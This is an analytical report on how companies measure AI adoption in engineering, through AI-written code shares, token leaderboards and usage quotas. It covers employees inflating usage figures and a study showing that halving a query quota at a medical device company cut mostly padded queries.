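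Adopters submitted 17.5% more changes a month than they otherwise would have (95% confidence interval 15.9% to 19.0%). The time they spent actively coding each change, adjusted for its size, didn't differ significantly. If anything, this looks like the case in which output grows and people work as much as before. However, the effect was largest in the first two months, and the researchers acknowledge that developers may have started using the feature just as they moved from planning to coding, which would exaggerate the effect. The feature was also meant for small edits, so the result may not apply to agents.

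The share of code written by AI can rise because the tool improves, even if managers apply no more pressure. In one experiment, Tabachnyk and colleagues randomly assigned more than 5,000 Google engineers to two versions of code completion for two weeks. One version gave the AI model more relevant code from the developer's files, and its users had an AI share 11% higher, in relative terms, than the other group's. Both groups worked at the same company under the same expectations, so the better tool caused the difference. An earlier change, which let the editor reuse suggestions and show them faster, came with a 41% relative increase in AI share. At least some of Google's rise therefore came from the tool becoming more useful.

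### Published figures and targets

Pichai has been imprecise about what the share measures. On a podcast in June 2025, he said that around 30% of Google's code used AI-generated suggestions "or whatever it is", according to a transcript on Amplenote, before turning to a metric he considered more important. Late that year, Google's finance chief put the share at nearly half, according to Free Press Journal's *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*. The 75% figure followed in April 2026, and news reports were still citing it in October.

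That month Pichai said the percentage was no longer relevant at Google, which now tracks productivity and quality instead (Fraga, 2026, *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*). The change is sensible, and its timing is also convenient because the share had reached 75% and could not double again.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that AI wrote 20 to 30% of the company's code, but TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* specifies that this applied to some projects. If Nadella chose projects where AI was doing well, the company-wide share would have been lower.

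Briefly's *Meta is pushing employees to use AI* quotes from a Business Insider report on an internal Meta document. The goal for Meta's creation organization in the first half of 2026 was for 65% of engineers to write more than 75% of their committed code (code saved to the repository's history) using AI. Some headlines reduced this to a 75% target, but the organization could meet the goal with a much lower overall share of AI-written code. If all engineers wrote the same amount of code, and 65% of them just passed the threshold while the rest used no AI, the overall share would be about 49%.

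Another target called for agents to assist with 55% of code changes across Meta's central product organizations in late 2025. This target counts whole changes, so it resembles the 90% in the worked example more than the 40%. Meta also wanted 80% of mid-level and senior engineers to adopt AI tools, but didn't specify how much code the tools should write. According to People Matters' *Meta sets AI coding targets, with some teams aiming for 75% usage*, the documents didn't make clear whether any of these goals affected performance reviews. A Meta spokesperson told Business Insider that the company rewards results achieved with AI rather than use alone.

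The Scalable Machine Learning organization, which builds AI infrastructure at Meta, aimed for 50% to 80% AI-assisted code in February 2026. A senior engineering manager there added, "We are not tracking this via metrics." It is strange to set a numerical target without measuring it, since the manager could not know whether the team had reached 50% or 45%. The target may have been meant as encouragement, to convey how much AI use was normal. Engineers there had less to fear than Liu Ming, whose score the company calculates every quarter, even though the top of the range was the same 80%.

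By September 2026, agents assisted with 93% of Meta's code changes, according to an internal memo obtained by The Information and described by 龙 in *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*. The memo also told staff that adoption was not a goal in itself. Both the 93% figure and Meta's earlier target of 55% count agent-assisted changes, but the target covered central product organizations and the later figure seems to cover the whole company, so comparing them may not show whether Meta exceeded the target.

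Some engineers at the AI labs say AI writes all of their code. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, reported in January that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had not written any code himself for more than two months. Cherny was talking about his own work, and as head of the team behind a coding agent, he has unusual skill with it and good reason to use it for everything. The 80% share that Anthropic measured across its production code four months later is better evidence of the share for an ordinary engineer there.

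The table lists the main company figures and targets by date. "Not given" means the company did not say whether it counted characters, lines or changes.

| Date | Company | Figure or target | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Google | 50% | Characters, code completion only, without pasted text | Chandra and Tabachnyk |
| October 2024 | Google | Over 25% of new code | Not given | McKenna |
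| March 2025 | Google | 28.7% with pasted text, 70.6% without | Characters, code completion only | Tabachnyk and colleagues |
| April 2025 | Google | Well over 30% of new code | Not given | Shibu |
| April 2025 | Microsoft | 20–30%, in some projects | Not given | TechSpot |
| August 2025 | Coinbase | 33%, with a target of 50% by the end of September | Not given | Shibu |
| September 2025 | Coinbase | About 40% of daily code | Not given | Armstrong's post on X |
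| Autumn 2025 | Google | 50% of new code | Not given | The Decoder |
| Late 2025 | Meta, central product organizations | Target of 55% agent-assisted | Code changes | Briefly |
| February 2026 | Meta, Scalable Machine Learning | Target of 50–80% AI-assisted | Not given | Briefly |
| First half of 2026 | Meta, creation organization | Target of 65% of engineers above 75% | Committed code, not specified further | Briefly |
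| April 2026 | Google | 75% of new code | Not given | The Decoder |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Over 80% | Lines merged to production | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Meta | 93% agent-assisted | Code changes | 龙 |

Almost every company in the table reports a high or rising share, but these figures are not a reliable way to rank the companies. Meta's 93% and Anthropic's 80% are in different units, so Meta could easily have the lower share of AI-written lines.

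### Whether anyone reads the code

The share of code written by AI describes only who wrote the code. Even if the share is 100%, a person may have read every line before the merge. Developers who use autocompletion almost unavoidably read some of the code. Chandra and Tabachnyk observe that code authors increasingly become reviewers. In March 2025, the average suggestion accepted by Google's developers added 62 characters, roughly one line. The developers accepted 45% of suggestions and rejected the rest, so they were evidently looking at them.

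When Pichai announced Google's 25% figure in 2024, he said that engineers reviewed and accepted the code. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse #113* found this more interesting than the percentage, because even a company with very extensive automated testing required human review before AI code reached its products.

The wording in April 2026 was slightly weaker. Pichai described the 75% as "AI-generated and approved by engineers", which The Decoder and TechSpot both reported as code that engineers had reviewed. Google may well still require a full review, but engineers can approve code without commenting, and the percentage doesn't show how often they did.

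It is much harder to assume that engineers have read the code when they use agents, which can present several hundred lines at once. At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code, but engineers still direct and review it, and an automated reviewer also checks every proposed change. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck, which means people there are still reviewing code but also gives the company a strong reason to have them review less of it.

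## Counting tokens, spending and active users

Identifying which lines of code came from AI takes a fair amount of infrastructure, so many companies instead count how much each employee uses AI tools. The usual metrics are weekly active users, queries, tokens and money spent, which all measure input to the work rather than its output. Employers have nevertheless put these metrics on leaderboards and set minimums for them, and some managers consult them when judging staff.

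### What each count records

Weekly active users are the people who used a tool at least once in the week, so their number measures how widely the tool has spread. Heavy users can't inflate it, because each person counts only once. But, like the threshold that He and colleagues used, it doesn't separate light users from heavy ones.

In April 2026, Steve Yegge, a veteran software engineer, publicly called AI adoption at Google shallow. Google answered that it had 40,000 weekly users of agents, and Yegge replied with a threshold of four million tokens a day. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, observe that both sides could be right, because a minority of people account for most of the use. Among the engineers they studied at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, the heaviest third of agent users consumed 79% of the tokens.

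A count of queries, the messages a person sends to an AI tool, measures how often people use it. Luo Fuli's demand for 100 conversations a day at Xiaomi was roughly this kind of measure. But a question about an error message counts the same as an instruction to an agent to rebuild a checkout page. A developer who explains a task well the first time also scores lower than one who has to ask nine more times.

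Tokens partly solve this problem, because a bigger job usually needs more of them. Measuring spending instead gives the finance department a figure it can use and gives more weight to expensive models. But spending also changes when a vendor changes its prices or the company negotiates a discount, even if everyone works exactly as before. In practice, the two measures rank people similarly. At JetBrains, the correlation between engineers' rankings by tokens and by the company's internal cost units was 0.97.

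### Why agents break token counts

When a developer chats with an AI model, the token count roughly follows the length of the conversation, which continues only while the developer keeps replying. An agent takes many steps by itself. At each step the software sends the model the whole history again, so the company pays for the same text many times.

Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each round adds 2,000 more. By the 50th round the history is 108,000 tokens long, but the model has processed nearly 3 million tokens in total because it processes the whole history again each round. After 100 rounds the total is almost 11 million, which is 3.7 times as many tokens for twice as many rounds.

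For *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had agents built on eight AI models attempt 500 real software problems four times each. On average, one task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation with several exchanges about code. A developer who had ten such conversations every working day would take nearly six months to use as many tokens as an agent uses on one task.

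The count also depends heavily on chance. It could differ by up to 30 times between two runs on the same problem, although the most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Accuracy rose a little between the cheapest run and the next cheapest, then leveled off. In the expensive runs, the agents viewed and edited the same files again much more often. A developer whose agent keeps returning to the same files would therefore rank above a colleague whose agent finds the fault at once.

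Harder problems tended to use more tokens, but the relationship was weak. About 7% of the tasks that experts estimated would take a person under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task estimated at over an hour. Token use also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. Newer models may waste less effort, but agents still re-send their history. At JetBrains in the summer of 2026, the median call to a model sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received.

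In the JetBrains study, token use was only loosely related to output, even though nobody had a target to meet. Agarwal and colleagues compared 404 engineers' token use over five weeks with the number of commits (saved changes) they made. In a week when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10% more commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, token use at the 90th percentile was between 39 and 240 times token use at the 10th.

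Some of the tokens that never led to a commit probably went to useful work. In a separate JetBrains survey, technical staff had used the agents for something other than coding in 89% of the cases they described, most often to analyze data, brainstorm or do research. A token count doesn't distinguish this work from abandoned attempts and wrong answers. It can also rise without any change in the work. A new model came out during the study, and in the weeks when engineers used it, they used about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits, so an engineer could have passed a fixed threshold just by switching models.

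Commits are a crude measure of work, and some JetBrains engineers may have been testing the company's own AI products. Still, if more tokens cause more commits, a target that doubled everyone's token use would raise commits by only about a tenth.

### Shopify's leaderboard

*The Pulse*, an April 2026 issue of Gergely Orosz's newsletter for software engineers, describes dashboards at several companies. The earliest token leaderboard Orosz knows of was Shopify's, in 2025. That June, Farhan Thawar, Shopify's head of engineering, told him that the company celebrated its heaviest users if they were doing great work with AI. If someone spent $1,000 in a month on Cursor, Thawar wanted to know why, because that person might have a team of agents building something valuable.

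Shopify has since renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" because it didn't want people to compete for the top places. Employees' token spending also appears on their internal profile pages. The company added "circuit breakers" that cut off a person's access if their spending jumps within a day. Employees can restore their access if the jump was deliberate. If it wasn't, the likely cause is a runaway agent that keeps using tokens when nobody wants it to. Thawar said the cut-offs had caught such agents and helped the company find bugs in its own systems.

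By his own account, Thawar also asks the top spenders what they are working on. This probably protects against waste better than the new name does, because anyone who had used tokens for show would have to explain it to the head of engineering. He says he found it more interesting to look for the people with the highest cost per token, who turned out to be doing in-depth work, than for those with the largest total bill.

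### Meta's 60 trillion tokens

A Meta employee built a leaderboard on the company intranet and named it "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's Claude. It covered more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250 and gave out titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard". The technology news site The Information revealed it in April 2026 and reported that Meta's staff had used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days.

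That is an average of about 708 million tokens per employee, or 24 million a day, which is six times Yegge's threshold for Google. But few employees are likely to have used close to the average. Munis (2026) reports in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* that the top user used 281 billion tokens, nearly 400 times the average. If that was the total for the 30 days, it comes to about 108,000 tokens a second around the clock. Nobody can type or read that fast, so this person was presumably running many agents in parallel.

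Estimates of the cost of Meta's token use differ widely. Orosz and the newsletter Engineering Leadership both put it at $900 million, Orosz using Anthropic's list prices and the newsletter using the public price of Claude Opus 4.6. That implies about $15 per million tokens. Munis values the top user's tokens at more than $1.4 million using the same model's lowest price, $5 per million. At that price, the whole company's use would cost about $300 million. Orosz thinks Meta probably gets a discount but could still have paid $100 million or more.

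| Basis of the estimate | Price per million tokens | Meta's total for 30 days | Average per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price, as Orosz estimates it | About $15 | $900 million | $10,600 |
| Lowest list price, as Munis gives it | $5 | $300 million | $3,500 |
| Orosz's lower figure, with a discount | About $1.70 | $100 million | $1,200 |

The gap between the first two rows probably comes from the mix of tokens. Vendors charge more for text a model writes than for text it reads, so an average of $15 makes sense only if the models wrote a large share of the 60 trillion. With agents, nearly all the tokens are text the model reads, which makes $300 million the more plausible figure at list prices. All three estimates assume that Claude processed all the tokens.

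Some executives consider heavy spending on tokens worthwhile. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that his best engineer spends the equivalent of his salary on tokens and is five to ten times more productive. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. Nvidia's chips run much of the world's AI, so he has a financial interest in high token use. The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* points out that nobody has published hard numbers to support such claims, and compares the practice to judging a truck driver by how much fuel they burn. At JetBrains, a tenfold rise in a person's token use went with only about 35% more commits, though Bosworth may be right about one exceptional engineer.

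### Microsoft, Salesforce and Amazon

Since January 2026, Microsoft has had an internal dashboard of its heaviest token users, introduced to encourage experiments with AI. According to Orosz, the top five included some of the company's most senior engineers, a group that used to write little code. Vice-presidents made the top 20 despite spending most of the day in meetings. Agents can run during meetings, so the vice-presidents may well have been getting something built, but the ranking doesn't measure how much time a person spends programming.

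Salesforce's system was aimed at light users. An engineer there told Orosz about a Mac widget that showed each person their own spending, updated every 15 minutes, next to the minimum the company expected. In April 2026 that minimum was $100 a month on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor. At $5 per million tokens, the combined $170 buys 34 million tokens, about a twentieth of the Meta average, so anyone who used agents regularly would probably have exceeded the minimum without trying. Salesforce also set maximums of $250 for Claude Code and $170 for Cursor, but employees could exceed them by pressing a button. A separate web page let everyone see any colleague's spending.

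Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and early in 2026 it began tracking token use on internal leaderboards. One of them, Kirorank, scored staff on their activity in Kiro, Amazon's AI tool for developers. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026) reports that high users could also earn badges called PhoneTool awards. One use a week was enough for a developer to count toward the 80% target, whereas every additional task improved their Kirorank score.

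### How employees inflate their numbers

The term "tokenmaxxing" became common in 2026. It means using AI more than the work needs in order to look good on a usage metric. The most detailed description comes from a Microsoft software engineer who spoke to Orosz anonymously. The engineer was fairly new, worried about job security, and did not want to be seen as someone who "uses too little AI", but had no interest in topping the dashboard.

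The engineer asked AI questions that the company's documentation already answered, even though using AI was ten times slower. They had it build a prototype of a feature they never intended to work on, gave it a few more prompts and threw the result away. They also gave agents work that the engineer could have done much faster by hand, and the agents failed at it.

According to the engineer at Salesforce, developers there asked Claude or Cursor to build products unrelated to their jobs. Many looked up their colleagues' spending and then spent slightly more than the average. If enough people do this, the average goes up, and they have to spend more the next month to stay above it.

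Some Meta employees left agents running for hours to raise their totals. At Amazon, some staff used MeshClaw, an internal tool for creating agents, to automate unnecessary work, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores*. MeshClaw can sort email, post in Slack and start the release of new code, so an agent with no real purpose could still do damage. One employee said MeshClaw's default security "terrifies me".

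Almost all of this evidence comes from a few anonymous employees. Orosz spoke to "a few engineers" at Meta and seems to have relied on one each at Microsoft and Salesforce. People who call their colleagues' work wasteful may not know what the agents were for. Agarwal and colleagues describe the reports of inflated usage as anecdotal. The evidence from Amazon is stronger, because Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president there, told staff that padding had raised the company's costs. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of any company's token use was waste, and even at Meta it could be most of the 60 trillion tokens or only a small part.

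Padding usage doesn't always take people out of the work. A throwaway prototype replaces nothing that a person would have done. But the Microsoft engineer habitually gave agents jobs that would have been quicker by hand. In this one person's account, pressure from above kept someone from writing code that they could have written and thought they should write themselves. At JetBrains, which had no target, about 70% of the engineers in the study's original group still used coding agents within a six-week period, so many developers use agents without a usage target to meet.

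### Good practice and broken promises

Leaderboards may have done some good at first. Orosz, who is scathing about tokenmaxxing, thinks Shopify's leaderboard worked well because it encouraged developers to try AI tools in 2025, when the tools were much weaker, and showed them who the heavy users were. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, that most people won't change how they work without an incentive, but warned that if a company tells people they will succeed by using more of something, "of course they'll use it more".

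These arguments fit a company where few people have tried the tools. They are much weaker once most developers use AI every week, since someone who runs agents daily doesn't need a ranking to discover them. The lessons also spread only if colleagues can see what the top users did. Shopify's head of engineering asked the top users directly, but colleagues can't learn how to use an agent from a list of names and totals.

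Companies also said that token counts didn't decide anyone's rating. Amazon told employees that it would not use the statistics in performance evaluations and discouraged managers from judging people by them. It told Lichtenberg (2026), for *‘We may be flying blind’*, that it measured tokens to understand cost and efficiency.

Several Amazon employees didn't believe that token counts would be kept out of performance reviews. "Managers are looking at it," one told the Financial Times. Amazon later restricted who could see the figures, but managers kept their access. Another employee admitted cheating on the leaderboard after management told them they weren't using AI enough, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Shuts Down Internal AI Leaderboard After Employees Cheated*. Employees had some reason to worry, since managers at Amazon Web Services were already considering AI adoption in promotions.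 Even if token counts stay out of reviews, a manager can still think less of someone with a low count.

In an October 2026 memo to engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), Amazon's senior engineers called metrics such as token use "deeply flawed" but wrote that they correlate well with the outputs that matter. The memo gives no figures for that correlation. It advises managers to look at the bottom tenth of AI adoption to learn why those teams aren't using AI effectively, and at the top tenth to check that they are delivering more. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) notes that the memo leaves open whether the numbers affect formal reviews or promotions. The memo calls work that doesn't benefit from current AI "a finding, not a failing", but requires the engineer to document why.

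### How the leaderboards came down

Claudeonomics went offline two days after The Information's report. Its makers wrote on the page that it had been "a fun way for people to look at tokens" and that they were closing it because someone had shared its data outside the company. Meta told Fortune that the employee had taken it down without being asked to by the company. Orosz suspects that Meta had realized how much waste it was encouraging, and finds it odd that it took press coverage for the company to realize this.

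One long-serving Meta engineer offered another theory, that the leaderboard existed to produce records of people working with AI, which Meta could use to train its next coding model. This is speculation, and it is hard to reconcile with the fact that an employee built the leaderboard independently. After the leaderboard closed, Meta continued to count tokens on a separate official dashboard, mainly for software engineers.

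Amazon shut Kirorank on 29 May 2026, less than three weeks after the Financial Times reported the padding. The official explanation was that the leaderboard had achieved its goal of getting employees to use AI. Several employees told 404 Media they suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost. Treadwell's comments to staff support that suspicion. He said the tool's creators had good intentions but that it had pushed up costs, and he asked staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI."

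Human Resources Director's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'* quotes a statement in which Amazon said that Kirorank was a beta, "not a formal or approved tool", and that a group of employees had built it to raise awareness of AI. Amazon kept its 80% weekly target and adopted a measure called "normalised deployments", meant to track engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code.

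## Why usage targets get gamed, and a measured case

Most reports of padded usage figures at technology companies come from anonymous employees, and none shows how much of the counted use was padding. Researchers described this kind of problem decades before companies tracked token use. In 2026, economists measured it at a company that had kept the full text of every question its staff asked an AI assistant.

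### Rewarding one thing while hoping for another

In his 1975 article *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, the management scholar Steven Kerr gave the example of universities, which hope their professors will teach well but reward them almost entirely for research. A company that ranks engineers by how many AI tokens they use makes the same mistake, because it hopes for better software but rewards the use of AI.

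In the same year, the British economist Charles Goodhart made a related point about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control. Goodhart's law is best known in the later wording of *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's comment on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In Strathern's example, the more everyone expects students to get an upper second in their degrees, the less anyone can learn about a student from that grade. Similarly, if every developer has to open an AI tool once a week, a manager can no longer use the weekly usage figure to find out who benefits from the tool.

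Goodhart's law is an adage and doesn't specify when a target does more harm than good. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked that out mathematically for an employee with several tasks, only some of which are measured. They start from a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to spend less time on skills the tests don't measure, such as creative thinking. In the model both can happen, because pay affects how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work.

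If we leave out an adjustment for risk, the best reward for the measured task is:

reward = B₁ − d × B₂

Here B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more measured work, and B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. The term d is how much unmeasured work the employee drops for each extra unit of measured work. If an extra hour of test preparation displaces an hour of other teaching that is worth just as much, the best reward is zero. If the displaced hour is worth more, the best reward is negative, even though test preparation has some value.

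Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage can be best even when part of a job is easy to measure. In their example, a homeowner hires a builder. The homeowner can easily tell whether the builder finished on time, but care and helpful advice are hard to measure, and the job is worthless without them. A bonus for speed would draw all the builder's attention to speed, so the homeowner shouldn't offer one. This result assumes the builder will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. That seems true of most developers too, who will usually fix a bug even if nobody counts the fixes.

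Usage metrics are a worse basis for rewards than test scores. A pupil with a higher score has usually learned something, so B₁, the marginal benefit of raising the measured number, is above zero. An extra AI query costs money and takes time, and it is worth something only if the employee gets a useful answer. Once an employee has run out of good questions, B₁ is zero or below, and any reward for further queries is too high.

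### A model of padding

The effect of a quota is easier to see in a small model, in which measured use (M) is useful use (U) plus padding (P):

M = U + P

Without a quota, an employee stops querying the AI tool when one more query wouldn't help enough to be worth writing. Suppose she reaches that point at U = 70 queries a month. Her employer then sets a monthly quota, Q, and fines anyone who misses it. If U is below Q and she wants to avoid the fine, she pads her usage with P = Q − U extra queries. If U is at least Q, she doesn't need any padding. The numbers below are invented.

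| Monthly quota | Useful queries | Padding | Measured use | Padding as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 0 | 70 | 0% |
| 100 | 70 | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| 200 | 70 | 130 | 200 | 65% |

Doubling the quota from 100 to 200 queries doubles measured use, which would probably please a manager looking at the dashboard, even though all 100 additional queries are padding. Cutting the quota back to 100 would halve measured use without losing anything of value.

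The model also implies that employees who pad will stop at exactly the quota, because the 201st query earns them nothing. A leaderboard has no such stopping point, since every extra query can move someone up the ranking. Employees who find padding more unpleasant than the fine will ignore the quota.

A quota can help if employees don't yet know what the tool can do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the employee got two poor answers in her first week and concluded that only about five queries a month were worth making. Under a quota of 100, she submits another 95 that she expects to be a waste of time and finds that 65 of them help. This is essentially Lütke's argument that people have to use AI a lot before they can judge it. But once she knows that 70 queries a month are worth making, the quota only makes her submit 30 pointless ones. And she might learn nothing at all if she fills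 the quota by pasting in the same question 95 times.

So a quota is easiest to defend when a tool is new and hardly anyone has tried it, and the case for it weakens as people gain experience. How much good and harm a quota does depends on how many people are in each position, which we can't learn from the model.

### A quota of 200 queries at MedTech

*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese medical device company under the pseudonym MedTech Corp, so it is not direct evidence about programmers. *The Double-Edged Sword of Mandatory AI Adoption* (Gong, Li and Pu, 2026), a teaching case on the same company, describes it as one of the few Asian firms in the top tier of the cardiovascular device market. The company had revenue of about 6 billion yuan in 2024 and nearly 9,000 employees, over 3,500 of them in production according to the teaching case.

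On 1 March 2025, MedTech opened an AI assistant to its roughly 5,000 other employees, who work in sales, research, technical support and administration. The company had built the assistant on DeepSeek's language models and adapted it to MedTech's technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. It was useful for tasks such as preparing for hospital visits. A salesperson could get a customer profile and a tailored pitch in about 10 minutes, instead of searching by hand for 40 to 60 minutes.

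Even so, only 14.8% of employees had submitted even one query by the end of March. On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered all 5,000 employees to submit at least 200 queries a month. Anyone who fell short would get a formal warning the first time and a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, for repeat shortfalls.

The quota comes to about ten queries per working day, a tenth of what Luo Fuli demanded at Xiaomi. In a month of 170 working hours, 2% of pay is about three and a half hours' wages, so an employee with no use for the assistant would save money by padding their count with needless queries if they could manage about one a minute. Typing or pasting in a short question takes less time than that, so we should expect plenty of padding.

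After the order, another 31.2% of employees tried the assistant for the first time in April, and 9.1% did in May. By the end of June, 59.1% of employees had tried it.

Gong and colleagues treat this rise as descriptive evidence only. Every branch got the quota on the same day, so there was no comparison group, and some employees would surely have tried a month-old tool anyway once colleagues mentioned it. But twice as many people started in April as in March, when the tool was newest, even though it was no more useful in April. It is hard to think of anything besides the quota that would have brought in nearly a third of the staff within a month. The quota probably caused most of the rise, which supports the view that pressure from management drives adoption, at least for first use.

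Employees who tried the tool did not necessarily come to rely on it, though. MedTech never removed the quota completely, so its records can't show how many of the new users would have continued without one. About 41% of employees had still not submitted a query by the end of June, after three months under threat of a fine. The study doesn't report how many people the company fined.

### What employees asked the assistant

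The pattern of use under the quota was close to what the padding model implies. Among employees who used the assistant, 12% of monthly totals were exactly 200, and 95% were no higher than 220. Genuine need would not cluster totals at a round number chosen by the chief executive's office. Employees also put off queries until late in the month. Each working day in the first half accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, compared with 7 or 8% for each of the last few days.

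Gong and colleagues then classified the queries, counting one as repeated if it exactly matched a query the same employee had already submitted that month. They used an AI model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, to label each query as clearly work-related, only weakly work-related, or personal and off-task. The model received the query's text and the employee's position, department and branch, but not the date or the quota in force, so its labels could not have favored one period over another.

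Its instructions included examples of each category. A question about electrical safety rules for medical devices was clearly work-related. The off-task examples included a request for a groom's speech and a question about whether cooking deep-sea fish in an air fryer at 180°C destroys the omega-3.

To check the results, three people independently classified 1,000 random queries. The AI model's agreement with the majority of the three was high, at 0.815 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers also compared the wording of each query with descriptions of the company and the employee's role, a method that doesn't rely on an AI model's judgment, and got similar results.

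Under the quota of 200, 31% of queries were repeated or off-task. The reasons to think this figure is too high are weak. Someone may repeat a question hoping for a better answer, and a person who asks about air fryers may learn something about using the assistant.

 Repeats clustered near the monthly deadline and became rarer when the quota fell, although the assistant stayed the same.

The figure is more likely too low than too high. A repeated query no longer counted as a repeat if one character was changed. The classifier also treated a single term from the employee's field as clearly work-related, so a salesperson could fill the quota by typing in product names. The researchers could see what employees asked but not whether they used the answers.

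### Halving the quota

After three months, branches told headquarters that employees found the quota of 200 queries a month time-consuming and hard to meet. In July 2025, headquarters cut it to 100 without first looking at what employees had been asking.

It announced the cut in a memo instead of a formal notice, which made the study possible. Some branches treated the memo as a new rule and told their staff, while others took it as a guideline and waited for written instructions. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 switched to the new quota in July, 8 switched between August and December, and 15 were still enforcing the old quota at the end of the year. The assistant's screen showed employees only how many queries they had submitted, so they depended on their branch to tell them the target.

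In each month from July on, some employees had a quota of 100 while others in the same company, with the same assistant, had a quota of 200. Gong and colleagues used difference-in-differences to remove the effects of fixed differences between employees and of anything that affected the whole company in a given month. The table gives the estimated effects of the lower quota.

| Monthly outcome per employee | Effect of the lower quota | 95% confidence interval |
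|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 | −42.9 to −16.9 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 | −33.1 to −19.0 |
| Work-related queries, not repeated | −2.7 | −14.2 to +7.5 |
| Sales (sales staff only) | about +7% | about +1% to +15% |

Total queries fell by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the fall. Their share of all queries fell from 31% to 18%. Users' monthly totals had clustered at exactly 200 under the old quota, but now clustered at exactly 100, where 11% of them landed. More people also went well past the target, with 25% of totals above 110, compared with only 5% above 220 under the old quota.

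The estimated drop of 29 queries, after the quota fell by 100, is an average over all employees, and in about 45% of the monthly records the employee submitted nothing. Someone who had been ignoring a quota of 200 could also ignore a quota of 100. The months with no queries also explain why average use, at about 95 queries a month, was so far below the original quota. Among people who used the assistant in a given month, the average was around 175.

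### How far to trust the 90% figure

The 90% figure combines two groups whose work-related use changed in opposite directions. Employees who had come close to 200 queries in at least one month under the old quota cut their use by about 59 queries, of which 39 were repeated or off-task and 20 were work-related. Everyone else submitted about 13 fewer repeated or off-task queries and 14 more work-related ones, so their total hardly changed.

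Many of the 20 work-related queries that people gave up were probably padding rather than useful queries. An employee with 200 queries and the average mix would have had about 138 that counted as work-related. If all of those had been useful, she would have kept submitting about 138 after the quota fell to 100. Instead, a large group stopped at exactly 100, so some of the queries they dropped must have been ones that the classifier counted as work-related but that were of little use to the people who wrote them.

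Interest in a tool evidently doesn't stop people from gaming a usage target. Employees who had tried the assistant before there was any quota also padded their usage. When the quota fell, they cut about 53 queries a month, 38 of which were repeated or off-task.

Another possible problem is that branches weren't assigned at random, so those that switched may have been different to begin with. Before the cut, employees in branches that later switched averaged 88 queries a month, compared with 67 in branches that never did, and 51% of them were active in a typical month, compared with 39%. Neither gap is statistically significant, and branch characteristics didn't predict when a branch would switch. But with only 42 branches, such tests can easily miss a real difference, and the switching branches were higher on every query count.

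A constant gap would not bias the result, but a gap that was already changing would, perhaps because staff in the heavier-using branches were tiring of the assistant faster. The researchers found no sign of this in the months before each switch, though the 19 branches that switched in July had only four such months, the first without a quota. When the researchers allowed each branch its own trend, total queries fell by 32 and work-related ones by almost 9, so repeated or off-task queries made up about 73% of the decline instead of 90%.

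The most convincing evidence is that employees in each branch clustered around 200 until that branch announced the lower quota, and then around 100. A gradual loss of interest would not move the cluster to the new target in the month of the announcement. The lower quota clearly reduced padding, and padding made up most of the drop, even if the 90% figure is too precise.

Highly specific work queries, such as those about a particular product and a particular customer, rose by 11.5 per employee a month, from a starting level of only 12 to 15. This doesn't fit the simple model, in which useful use stays the same. Perhaps employees with less padding to do thought harder about their remaining questions. But branches announced the new quota through notices or meetings, and a meeting might have reminded employees what the assistant was for. First use also rose briefly around the time of the switch,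 which would fit either explanation.

### The rise in sales

The 7% rise in sales is the study's most striking result but also its least certain. Gong and colleagues had individual sales figures for more than 500 employees in eight branches. The rise held when they left out any one branch, and it remained statistically significant under a method designed for small numbers of branches. But the interval around the estimate runs from about 1% to 15%, and eight branches leave a lot of room for coincidence.

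Padding alone does not easily explain the size of the effect. Sales staff submitted about 30 fewer queries a month after the cut. If each query took a minute, that saved half an hour, or about 0.3% of a month's work. In the study's month-to-month data, each additional repeated or off-task query was associated with about 0.025% lower sales. At that rate, the 28 such queries that sales staff dropped would account for a rise in sales of about 0.7%, a tenth of the estimated effect.

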